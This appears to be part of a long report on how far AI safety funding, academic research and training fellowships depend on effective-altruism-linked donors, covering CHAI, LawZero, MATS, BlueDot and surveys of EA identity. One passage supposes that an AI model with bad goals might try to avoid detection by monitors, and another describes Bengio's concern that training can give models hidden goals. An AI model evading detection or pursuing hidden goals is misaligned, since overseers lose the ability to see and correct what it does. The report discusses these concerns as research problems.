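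Tallinn's choice of recommenders doesn't always keep out EA influence. In a 2021 round worth $9.6 million, a recommender who was not an effective altruist calculated that more than half the money went to groups with explicit EA branding. That count included Lightcone, which shows how blurred the boundary between the rationalist and EA communities already was. The recommender thought EA reputations and relationships had largely captured the round, although SFF had no formal tie to the movement. Most of the other recommenders used EA frameworks, whether or not they called themselves effective altruists.

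Funding, as well as different founding dates, supports the case that these are two communities. Lightcone carried on after Good Ventures stopped supporting rationalist community-building. MIRI replaced Open Philanthropy's grants with cryptocurrency money and savings. Tallinn had his own reasons for caring about AI and would presumably keep them if EA disappeared. The Centre for Effective Altruism, EA's main organisation, received only $117,000 from SFF in 2025, so losing his support would have little effect on it.

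The evidence fits two communities that share one labour market and, increasingly, one grantmaking system. Rationalists are a separate source of the field's early ideas and of Tallinn's money, but much less so of staff and advice. People who leave EA organisations may well go to work for rationalist ones, and the same people assess grant applications for both.

Whether the rationalist and EA communities count as one network or two makes little difference to the EA-linked share of the field's funding. Manifund's November table lists $35 million from SFF for 2025 and an expected $109 million from SFF and Lightcone Commons together for 2026. Counting that money as EA-linked in the middle sense would raise the middle share from 88% to 95% for 2025 and from 71% to 77% for 2026. Even if it is treated as wholly separate, rationalist money is far too small to replace Coefficient's, and Tallinn would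 have to give many times as much as he does now to offer the field a real alternative.

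## Senior machine learning academics and who pays for their safety work

Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were famous AI researchers long before they began to warn about AI, and none of them seems to have come to the subject through EA. But EA-linked donors paid for most of the launch of Russell's safety centre and helped to launch Bengio's. Hinton doesn't run a safety group that would need funding.

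### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Russell's interest in AI safety came before Open Philanthropy's money. He teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. They closed its first edition, in 1995, by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. In August 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) to study how machines could learn what people want. By then he was an increasingly strong advocate of safety research, according to Conn (2016) in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

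But his centre needed that money. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year, so the grant would cover 56–74% of that. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but most of this was already allocated or soon would be. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7–10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the NSF's answer, which was months away and might well be no.

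Open Philanthropy understood that Russell wouldn't announce a centre without substantial new funding, and knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. A donor has some reason to think its money was essential, but Berkeley staff checked this account before publication. Without the grant, the centre would probably have opened later or on a smaller scale, if at all.

Open Philanthropy also wanted Russell's academic standing, which its existing grantees couldn't offer. It considered him more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of his seniority, and it hoped that a centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of machine learning. Seven professors from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan joined him. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

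CHAI received another $200,000 in 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a five-year renewal worth almost $12 million. Together with the earlier grant, these total $17.7 million. The five years end in 2026, so CHAI must now renew or replace that support. If a centre led by one of the best-known people in AI struggled to find other donors, less famous professors could expect to do worse.

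### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio, who works in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes how he came to fear the technology he helped create. He read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019 and understood the argument, but didn't take in what it meant for his own career. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, and continued with his own work.

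Karnofsky once assumed that the experts who were not worried had good reasons. Bengio was one of those experts, and by his own account his reasons were poor. He writes that he was "somehow looking the other way".

ChatGPT changed this. TIME reported that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to it and needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust. He first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. GPT-4 reasoned even better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the computing power and data. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method for giving neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, so he had some idea of how soon the remaining gap might close. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

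He then signed the 2023 open letter that asked for more caution about systems stronger than GPT-4, and read more about safety. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

In this account, Bengio writes about his grandson, who was 20 months old, and mentions neither EA nor the longtermist argument about the vast number of future people. In April 2026 he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that even a 1% chance of disaster was unacceptable, and that he wanted his children to have a future and a democracy to live in.

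Some of what Bengio read came from people whom EA donors supported. Russell published *Human Compatible* while Open Philanthropy was funding his centre, and Bengio's essay borrows a point about caution from Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI. But Bengio changed course when he saw what the new models could do, which he would have seen even if EA had never existed. Russell's book alone had not persuaded him. His account is also credible because it includes the unflattering admission that he was "wrong and short-sighted" about the work that made his name.

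### Who pays for LawZero

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. Developers train today's language models to continue human text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks both steps can give a model hidden goals. He wants instead to train a model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would distinguish what someone said from facts such as mathematical proofs or measurements. Other developers could use the model to estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

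LawZero began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from four named donors and others, according to *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025). The Gates Foundation gave a grant in August 2025, and LawZero (2025) then put its total funding at more than $35 million. LawZero didn't disclose the size of the grant, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025), but the increase suggests about $5 million if no other gifts arrived that summer.

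| Date | Funder | Amount | Narrowest sense in which it is EA-linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Part of nearly $30 million | Middle |
| June 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | Part of the same sum | Broad |
| June 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Part of the same sum | Broad |
| June 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Part of the same sum | None |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Undisclosed | None |
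| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | None |

The Future of Life Institute counts in the broad sense because Open Philanthropy co-funded its first grants.

The government commitment in the last row changes the answer. LawZero (2026) described it as "up to" C$300 million, or about $215 million, and no split between the two governments is available. The full amount is about six times both what LawZero had raised from philanthropists and the size of Britain's Alignment Project. If the governments pay in full, Open Philanthropy's money would make up only 12% of the $250 million total, even if it had given the entire $30 million at the launch, which it didn't.

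LawZero would therefore survive if every EA-linked donor left, though a year earlier it might not have. Three of the four named launch donors were EA-linked in the middle or broad sense, and their money helped pay for the staff and early research that LawZero could show to governments.

Government money brings its own pressures. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from markets and governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). It will spend some of the new money on a Berlin office and on computing in Canadian data centres, and Canada's AI minister praised it for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Ministers who want a national AI industry may lose patience with a project that produces only a safety monitor.

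The sum is also small compared with the billions of dollars Bengio would need for his eventual goal of training a Scientist AI as large as the leading companies' models. Critics doubt that he can finish it before those models make it irrelevant. No EA-linked donor except perhaps Coefficient could contribute much of that amount.

EA networks still help LawZero recruit. The notes published with Wiblin's interview directed readers to the 80,000 Hours job board for LawZero's vacancies.

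If LawZero receives the grant evenly over five years, it will get about $43 million a year. Adding that to the philanthropic and government spending already counted for 2026 lowers the middle estimate of the EA-linked share across the whole field only slightly, from 66% to 65%.

### Hinton's influence without a budget

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had once expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people, but no longer thought so.

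One of Hinton's reasons, which Bengio repeats, is that identical copies of a digital neural network can exchange what they have learned directly, many orders of magnitude faster than people, who can share what they know only by talking, at roughly 39 bits a second. A thousand copies could each read different books and then combine what they learned, so that every copy benefited from all the reading. Hinton concludes that a machine that learned as well as a human would soon know far more than any human. Accepting or rejecting this argument doesn't require an opinion on effective altruism.

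No donor can silence Hinton by withdrawing a grant, but EA-linked money did help to publicise his views. He and Bengio were the lead signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, ahead of the heads of the big AI companies, according to Obsolete, a publication about AI. Newspapers would have quoted Hinton anyway, but getting hundreds of researchers and executives to sign the one-sentence statement took an organisation with staff, and EA-linked donors had helped to fund the Center.

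### Schmidt Sciences and the National Science Foundation

Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, gives academics the clearest alternative to Coefficient. Its AI Safety Science programme began in February 2025 with $10 million for 27 projects, about $370,000 each, according to its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The researchers are developing tests meant to help make language models less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused. Michael Belinsky, who leads the programme, said that philanthropists, AI companies and governments were all underfunding this science.

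The recipients hold very different views, and applicants evidently don't need to expect a catastrophe to win a grant. Recipients include Bengio, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly.

Even so, the programme gets support from other parts of the field. The Center for AI Safety supplies computing power and OpenAI supplies access to its models. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* summarises the foundation's 2026 call for proposals, which starts with misalignment, specifically why models still learn goals that fail under pressure or in long interactions despite their developers' safety measures. This is close to the problem that worried Karnofsky in 2016. A mainstream science funder now pays people to study it, though on a much smaller scale than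 Coefficient.

The American government has paid for some of the same work. In 2023 the NSF opened a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for research on keeping machine-learning systems safe in unexpected conditions. Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked donor, provided some of the money for these federal grants. If it had withdrawn, the NSF could have run a smaller competition with its own money. This is a much weaker dependence than CHAI's, because the NSF already had the staff, reviewers and applicants.

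### Newer projects at universities

Most academics who have recently taken up safety projects are less famous than Bengio. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon had spent years studying how to stop people from fooling neural networks with small changes to their inputs. His safety project now has Schmidt funding, and he also sits on OpenAI's board, according to the university. Daniel Kang and Bo Li, computer scientists at the University of Illinois, lead projects in the same programme (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). Nothing suggests that any of the three entered the field through EA, and their grants don't come from EA-linked donors.

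In December 2025 a different funder, Coefficient, awarded two professors in Canada, Pascal Poupart of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton, $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer and more reliable. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes the donor as wanting "to help others as much as possible". The professors don't have to share that philosophy to accept the grant.

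Losing such a grant would do less damage at a university than at a nonprofit. The university usually pays a professor's salary, while grants pay for students, postdoctoral researchers and computing. If Coefficient stopped funding him, Poupart would presumably keep his job, but his next student might work on something else.

The mainstream network is also small. Kolter and Bengio both have Schmidt funding, and Schmidt Sciences lists both as members of the Alignment Project's advisory board.

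### How much academic research counts as safety

About 2% of AI research in the years up to 2022 concerned safety, according to a Georgetown University analysis described in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*. The amount of safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. The analysis covered topics such as robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs change), fairness and transparency. It ends before ChatGPT could have had much effect, so today's figure may be quite different.

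The count depends heavily on whether it includes those topics. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech estimated that at least 84,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If 2% of them worked on safety, that would be about 1,700 people. He also cited a 2019 review of research on the dangers of very advanced AI, which covered about 110 researchers. Perhaps a third of such work took place at universities, which suggests fewer than 40 academics.

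EA-linked donors pay for hardly any of the wide field, since science agencies and universities supported work on robustness and fairness long before those donors arrived. But they were often the main source of money in the narrow field, which is much closer to the AI safety field.

### Leech's case for academia

Leech thought the narrow count missed much useful work. Some research that makes AI more capable also makes present systems safer, and some research on present systems will help people control far more advanced ones. Because academia is so large, even a small overlap between its research and safety work could match everything EA-linked researchers do.

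He turned this into a simple model, illustrated here with mostly invented numbers. If 80% of academic AI work aims at greater capability and 5% of that also makes present systems safer, this safety benefit comes from 4% of all the work. The 2% that is directly about safety brings the total to 6%. If a tenth of that 6% bears on controlling very advanced AI, the relevant share is 0.6%, or about 500 of the 84,000 academics. Leech assumed that work with another purpose was worth 80% less than work aimed at the problem, so the 500 would count as about 100, close to the 110 in the 2019 review.

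The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If only 1% of current safety work helps with very advanced AI, the result falls from 100 to 10. Leech had little confidence in his estimates and disclosed that, as a doctoral student, he had an interest in the answer. He later reviewed the post and judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

Critics in the comments on Leech's post mostly objected to the 80% discount. Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, thought alignment needed focused attention and that people working on other problems would rarely solve its core by accident. He credited EA-linked researchers with about 70% of the valuable work. On that estimate, the 500 academics in the example above would do as much valuable work as about 47 of the 110 specialists, a discount of about 91%. Another commenter was unsure whether ignorance of the larger risk reduced the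 value of someone's work by 10% or by 98%.

Hospital AI shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. One commenter who was helping to install AI systems in radiology clinics had to build more models to catch unusual images and check that each scan showed the right part of the body. Hospitals will pay for this work without EA donors. A method for noticing unfamiliar inputs might also help to control a more powerful system. But a model with bad goals might try to avoid detection, a problem that doesn't arise when checking for scans of the wrong body part.

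Leech also argued that commercial pressure would bring more people to the harder problem. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust might rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy it, so its makers would have to learn how to give it better goals. Companies have since hired large safety teams, but they have the least commercial incentive to work on failures that appear only after a system has become very powerful, which are the failures that brought Russell and Bengio to the subject.

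This helps explain how academics can work on safety for reasons unrelated to EA and still depend on EA-linked funding. Agencies and companies readily pay for safety research that improves today's products. Professors who worry about losing control of much stronger systems have fewer places to apply, and the largest is still Coefficient. Bengio's LawZero has escaped this dependence with government money, but few other researchers have his standing with governments.

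## Training and fellowship programmes

Newcomers to AI safety, few of whom are established professors, often take an online course and then compete for a fellowship in which an experienced researcher supervises their first project. They can now do both without joining an EA group, but Coefficient Giving funds many of the programmes, and selectors often look for ways of thinking that are common in EA.

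### One route into the field

*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026), an EA Forum post, describes an invented software engineer, Maya, who first hears about the risks of AI in a YouTube video. It also lists podcasts, books, news stories, friends, protests and university groups as places where people start. Some of these are part of EA, such as the 80,000 Hours podcast and student EA groups. Others, such as a documentary or a protest against data centres, can reach people who have never heard of the movement.

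Maya then finds a free course from BlueDot Impact. BlueDot says each of its courses takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time. To get in, she answers open questions about her experience and plans. In 2024, BlueDot based most of its admissions decisions on three such questions, according to *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024). BlueDot gave some good applicants middling ratings because their "path to impact" was vague.

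To build her technical skills, Maya takes ARENA, a five-week course in London. It teaches programmers to examine what happens inside a neural network, train AI agents by trial and error, and design tests for language models. ARENA says it selects people for technical ability and for how likely they are to work on safety instead of general AI development. Maya could also join SPAR, a part-time remote programme in which participants work with a mentor on a three-month research project.

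MATS is harder to get into. The first stage asks for a résumé, two essays and references, and takes one to three hours, according to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. A language model then helps grade the applications. The unsigned analysis *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the scoring formula for the main research track in summer 2026 as 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills.

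MATS also reduced applicants' research scores if their experience was far from the projects they wanted to join. For example, an applicant who scored 8 out of 10 for research, 7 for technical skills and 6 for soft skills would get a total of 7.35 if their research closely matched the project. If their research was in a distant field, MATS would multiply their research score by 0.6, and their total would fall to 5.75.

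About 2,200 people applied that summer. Some 600 reached the last stage, where mentors ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports that references from AI safety organisations helped most. A reference from someone Maya met through SPAR could therefore probably help her more than one from her old boss.

MATS gives each fellow $19,200 for living expenses, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing and food. A fellow's mentor might work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. After the programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of recent applicants received, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21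 that it had given them a mentor's reference.

Real routes into the field are messier. One commenter on the pipeline overview, who worked for a traditional grantmaker, had been vaguely aware of EA and AI safety for years but became serious about AI only after seeing a Coefficient job advertisement on LinkedIn and contacting a college classmate who worked at Coefficient. The classmate sent links to 80,000 Hours and similar EA career services. Coefficient turned the commenter down, but the commenter followed the links and eventually took a BlueDot course.

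### Who started the programmes and who pays

| Programme | Origin | Known funder | Intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Cambridge reading groups and EA Cambridge | Coefficient Giving | 3,500 in 2024 |
| ARENA | Founded by the researcher Callum McDougall | Coefficient Giving | 56 in its first two courses of 2026 |
| SPAR | Existing scheme that Kairos took over in 2024 | Coefficient Giving, through Kairos | 309 in autumn 2025; over 500 expected a year later |
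| MATS | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Coefficient Giving | About 120 per cohort, three cohorts a year |
| GovAI fellowships | Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy, in its early years | 74 in 2025 |
| Horizon fellowships | Horizon Institute for Public Service | Open Philanthropy, as of 2023 | No figure |
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic | Anthropic | No figure |

MATS began in 2021 as part of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group, and became independent by summer 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. BlueDot also began in 2021, through reading groups in Cambridge. The people who ran BlueDot's 2022 alignment course worked for EA Cambridge at the time.

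BlueDot has taught more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million (BlueDot Impact, *About us*). At least 43% of that money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave about $5 million in 2024 (Open Philanthropy, *BlueDot Impact General Support*, 2024) and $25.6 million later. ARENA, which is much smaller, received about $1 million from Open Philanthropy in January 2025 (Longterm Wiki, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*).

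The largest recent commitment went to Kairos, which runs SPAR, supports university AI safety groups and holds workshops for people considering a career change. Kairos announced in 2026 that Coefficient had given it $50 million for two years. It had grown from three employees in January to twelve by the time of the announcement. Kairos also thanked Coefficient's staff for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans.

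One of those plans is Talent Commons, a database where programmes and employers can share information about applicants who consent. Kairos hopes it will become the usual place to look for recruits. It could help people without contacts in the field, but it would also give a Coefficient-funded organisation a large role in deciding whom employers notice.

The programmes already supply applicants and mentors to one another. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, looks for applicants who have taken a first step such as a BlueDot course. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot mentors MATS fellows who want to start a safety company or bring more people into the field. The pipeline overview suggests that newcomers try BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR before MATS. Losing one large programme could therefore leave several others with fewer qualified applicants.

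AI companies also support this system. Anthropic funds its own fellows, and many MATS mentors are company employees who volunteer their time. A programme like Anthropic's could continue without EA-linked donors, but an AI company would be choosing and paying the fellows.

### How applicants hear about the programmes

BlueDot's account of its March 2024 alignment course gives the clearest breakdown of recruitment channels. Of the people it accepted, 20% had heard about the course from the EA community and 15% from 80,000 Hours, so at least 35% came through EA. Another 20% had heard about it through general recommendations, some of which may have come from EA members. Only 8% found the course through a web search.

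| How applicants heard of the course | Share BlueDot accepted |
|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% |
| Rational Animations, a YouTube channel | 15% |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% |

BlueDot's selectors didn't consider how applicants had found the course. Jones thought applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours did well in selection because they were more likely to frame the problem as BlueDot does and had already thought about their path to impact. They also did somewhat better on the course. Thirty per cent of the LessWrong group and 16% of the 80,000 Hours group produced high-quality projects, compared with roughly 13% of all participants.

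People from other channels could do well too. Only 7% of those who came through a web search dropped out, compared with 17% overall. Participants who came through Rational Animations were more likely than average to attend nearly every session. BlueDot's LinkedIn advertisements brought in no strong participants, but early data from the next course suggested that the advertisements had become at least ten times as cost-effective.

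By 2026, news about AI was drawing many more applicants to these programmes. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its autumn round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants told Kairos that recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had prompted their interest. Applications to MATS rose from 1,296 to 2,210 between two consecutive cohorts, and those to ARENA rose from about 370 to 571.

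EA is unlikely to have grown nearly as fast, so most of the extra applicants probably came from outside it, although news about AI may also have prompted existing EA members to apply. These numbers don't show which applicants were accepted. Kairos says many of the additional applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones also rose.

The programmes have added new recruitment channels while keeping the old ones. MATS has advertised on the EA Forum and on an academic mailing list for language researchers. SPAR also recruits on the EA Forum. ARENA still deliberately advertises in "relatively narrow channels", including the 80,000 Hours job board, because it wants people who already know something about AI safety. This avoids sorting through thousands of unsuitable applications, but makes ARENA less likely to find people who have never encountered EA.

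### BlueDot's study of its 2022 course

BlueDot received 450 applications for its 2022 alignment course and offered 342 places. Staff judged from the applications that 18 of the 342 people (5%) already worked on AI safety. They later looked up each participant online and sent a survey in January 2024, and counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot reported this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

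That is an increase of 105 people, but BlueDot doesn't claim the course caused all of it. Eighty-five of them had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good jobs sooner and do them better. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most would not have entered the field without the course.

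On this estimate, the course changed the careers of about 6% of its participants. It cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total, which is £7,500 for each of the 20 people whose careers changed. If half of them would have joined the field anyway, the cost per additional person doubles to £15,000. That is still much less than the $43,200 that MATS now provides for each fellow's living costs and computing.

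Critics objected that BlueDot's original headline equated working on AI safety with having an impact. Someone can have a safety job and achieve nothing, or reduce risks from AI in a job that BlueDot wouldn't have counted. BlueDot changed the headline to refer only to working on AI safety.

The study also had no comparison group. ChatGPT was released between the course and the survey, and both public interest and the number of safety jobs grew. Some applicants BlueDot rejected must also have entered the field, but nobody counted them. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that people take such courses because they are already interested, so the organisers can never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

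The 85 people who already wanted safety careers matter most for the question of independence. An EA group ran the course, so many of them had probably been introduced to AI safety through EA. If so, in 2022 the course mainly helped people who had come from EA make further progress in the field.

### Outcomes in 2025 and 2026

Newer figures are no better than earlier ones at separating a programme's effect from its choice of participants. MATS says 75% of people who finished before 2026 now work in the field. BlueDot says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Kairos used an AI agent to search for former participants, had staff check each result, and found about 80 in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations.

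*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including the Horizon and Anthropic fellowships. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot didn't define an "impactful role" or explain how it calculated its 25% figure.

ARENA's more detailed figures show how misleading a simple placement rate can be. Six of the 26 people who finished its summer 2026 course had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six others were being considered for jobs, and only two of those opportunities had come directly from ARENA.

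Thomas-Walters suggests comparing people who barely got into a programme with people who barely missed out. Suppose 100 people just above the cut-off take part and 100 just below it don't, and eighteen months later 60 of the first group and 45 of the second work in AI safety. The programme would seem to have raised the chance of a safety career by 15 percentage points. Readers who saw only its 60% placement rate might credit it with four times that effect.

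The two groups would probably be similar at the start, because selection is imprecise. In three MATS cohorts, the information in applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. But most programmes are small, so they would need to combine their data. The comparison also wouldn't show whether an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, in which case the programme changed who got the job without adding anyone to the field.

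Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to speed up the careers of very promising people, some of whom might have entered the field anyway. He opposed choosing participants at random because volunteer mentors want the strongest candidates and MATS may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities. Thomas-Walters answered that her design doesn't require programmes to change how they select people, since they already have the scores from past applications.

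Kidd also said Coefficient had privately done several detailed evaluations of MATS. If so, the largest donor knows much more about the programme's effects than other funders do.

### Do newcomers have to adopt EA's norms?

Some programmes favour people who think in ways that EA encourages. BlueDot preferred applicants with a clear path to impact, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment" as well as skill. The pipeline overview recommends teaching newcomers EA's intellectual history so they can understand the culture around them. It also suggests that fellowships spend time on cause prioritisation (comparing problems to decide which deserves the most effort), although its author is unsure whether this would help.

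A request for a path to impact is only weak evidence of EA influence, since a cancer charity might also ask a researcher how their work would help patients. The suggestion about cause prioritisation is more specific to EA, but its author made it because many people on research programmes reportedly don't care much about existential risk and may choose a job at an AI company over one at a safety organisation. That complaint would be less common if the programmes reliably taught newcomers to think like effective altruists.

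Some graduates' career choices support the view that the field has become independent of effective altruism (EA). In a 2024 survey, three MATS alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, and two of them were helping to train new models at Anthropic. They may still care about safety, and one described the job as including alignment. But a fellowship funded by EA-linked donors evidently can't control what its graduates do next.

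Familiarity with EA doesn't guarantee entry to AI safety. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* is by someone who had completed a selective fellowship for school students and read a lot of 80,000 Hours' advice, but spent six months applying to other fellowships without success. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals from other fields, such as law and technology, with an average of 15 years' experience. They found entering AI safety more complicated than any other career change they had made.

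The programmes reward knowledge of the AI safety field more clearly than loyalty to EA. In 2022 people mostly had to get that knowledge through EA or rationalist groups, but now they can get it from BlueDot, a university AI safety group or a Kairos workshop. Many of the 80 people Kairos placed had used no AI safety programmes except its own. A newcomer can therefore get a full-time job without ever attending an EA event, whether or not they would call themselves an effective altruist.

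This is independence from EA in the narrow sense, but most of these newcomers still depend on EA in the middle sense, because Coefficient pays for their courses and training. If Coefficient withdrew, Kairos would lose about $25 million a year, and BlueDot and ARENA would lose a major funder. The number of places would probably fall sharply while applications are reaching record levels.

Some people who lost their places could still learn from free materials or apply to company fellowships. The field also might not need to replace every place. Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found a strong supply of young researchers but a shortage of senior people to supervise them. Thomas-Walters reports her estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026. Closing some junior programmes might therefore do less immediate harm than losing a few dozen experienced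 mentors, many of whom already draw salaries from AI companies.

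## What surveys say about EA identity among AI safety workers

Nobody knows what share of AI safety workers consider themselves effective altruists, because no representative survey has measured it. The closest surveys either covered other questions or mainly reached people whom EA organisations already knew.

### What researchers have asked so far

MATS could easily ask its alumni whether they identify with EA, because it knows who has completed its fellowship. Its 2024 and 2025 alumni surveys were both about careers. According to MATS, 72 people from its first four programmes answered the 2024 survey, a response rate of 46%. The 2025 answers came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS data.

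*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, divided into safety researchers, academics and people in industry. The questions covered their familiarity with safety research, their beliefs about the risks and the arguments that changed their minds. None of the questions was about EA, so the results can't be used to compare the three groups on it.

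A more recent survey shows how hard it is to agree on who should be asked. In February 2026, attendees of a small summit on existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave their views on AI risk and how to spend the field's resources. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

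One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook and had given them memos by prominent people with that outlook. The organisers had then presented the results, he said, as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser agreed that the guests were selected for their beliefs, but said this was to be expected at an event on existential risk and doubted that the memos had much effect. Another critic replied that MIRI, academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause also care about existential risk but don't all share that outlook.

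In the EA Survey, the research group Rethink Priorities asks EA members about their work and opinions. The results can help show how many members work on AI, but not what share of AI safety workers are members, because that also depends on the size of the field. If 300 EA members worked in AI safety, they would make up 60% of a field of 500 people but only 15% of a field of 2,000.

### How the choice of sample changes the answer

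Suppose the field has 1,000 workers, of whom 300 are EA members, and a researcher posts a questionnaire on the EA Forum. If 30% of the members and 10% of the others respond, the researcher gets 90 answers from members and 70 from everyone else. The sample is then about 56% EA, although the field is 30% EA.

A bigger sample wouldn't solve this. If both response rates doubled, the researcher would have 320 answers, 180 of them from members, and the result would still be wrong at 56% but would look more reliable.

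Correcting the figure requires knowing how much more likely effective altruists were to respond than others. If *s* is their share of the sample and they were *r* times as likely as others to respond, their true share of the field is *s* ÷ (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). The true share behind the 56% figure could therefore vary widely, depending on *r*.

| How likely EA members were to answer, compared with others | True EA share of the field |
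|---|---|
| Half as likely | 72% |
| Equally likely | 56% |
| Twice as likely | 39% |
| Three times as likely | 30% |
| Five times as likely | 20% |

Who answers a survey of the AI safety field depends heavily on where people hear about it. In early 2021, a group called AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in AI safety and shared its questionnaire as widely as it could. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who had worked on the survey estimated from the timing of the answers that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. If one YouTuber's audience can supply half of a sample, a survey advertised mainly on the EA Forum can't give a fair estimate of how many AI safety workers are effective altruists.

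### What EA leaders wanted in 2023

The most direct questions about EA's relation to AI safety come from a survey that the Centre for Effective Altruism ran in August and September 2023. The Centre sent the survey to 45 people it had invited to the upcoming Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who work on building the EA movement, and 41 answered. The invitees included MacAskill, Robinson, Habryka, Berger of Open Philanthropy and Erwan of BlueDot. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

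| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should not present EA ideas or assume EA frameworks | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | 5.4 |
| Building particular fields should get more attention than building EA | 4.7 |
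| Some EA principles should become a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |

The leaders wanted EA to keep introducing people to AI safety, but they didn't want AI safety to introduce everyone to EA and were willing to let it recruit under its own name. On average, they thought 47% of EA's resources should go to reducing existential risk from AI.

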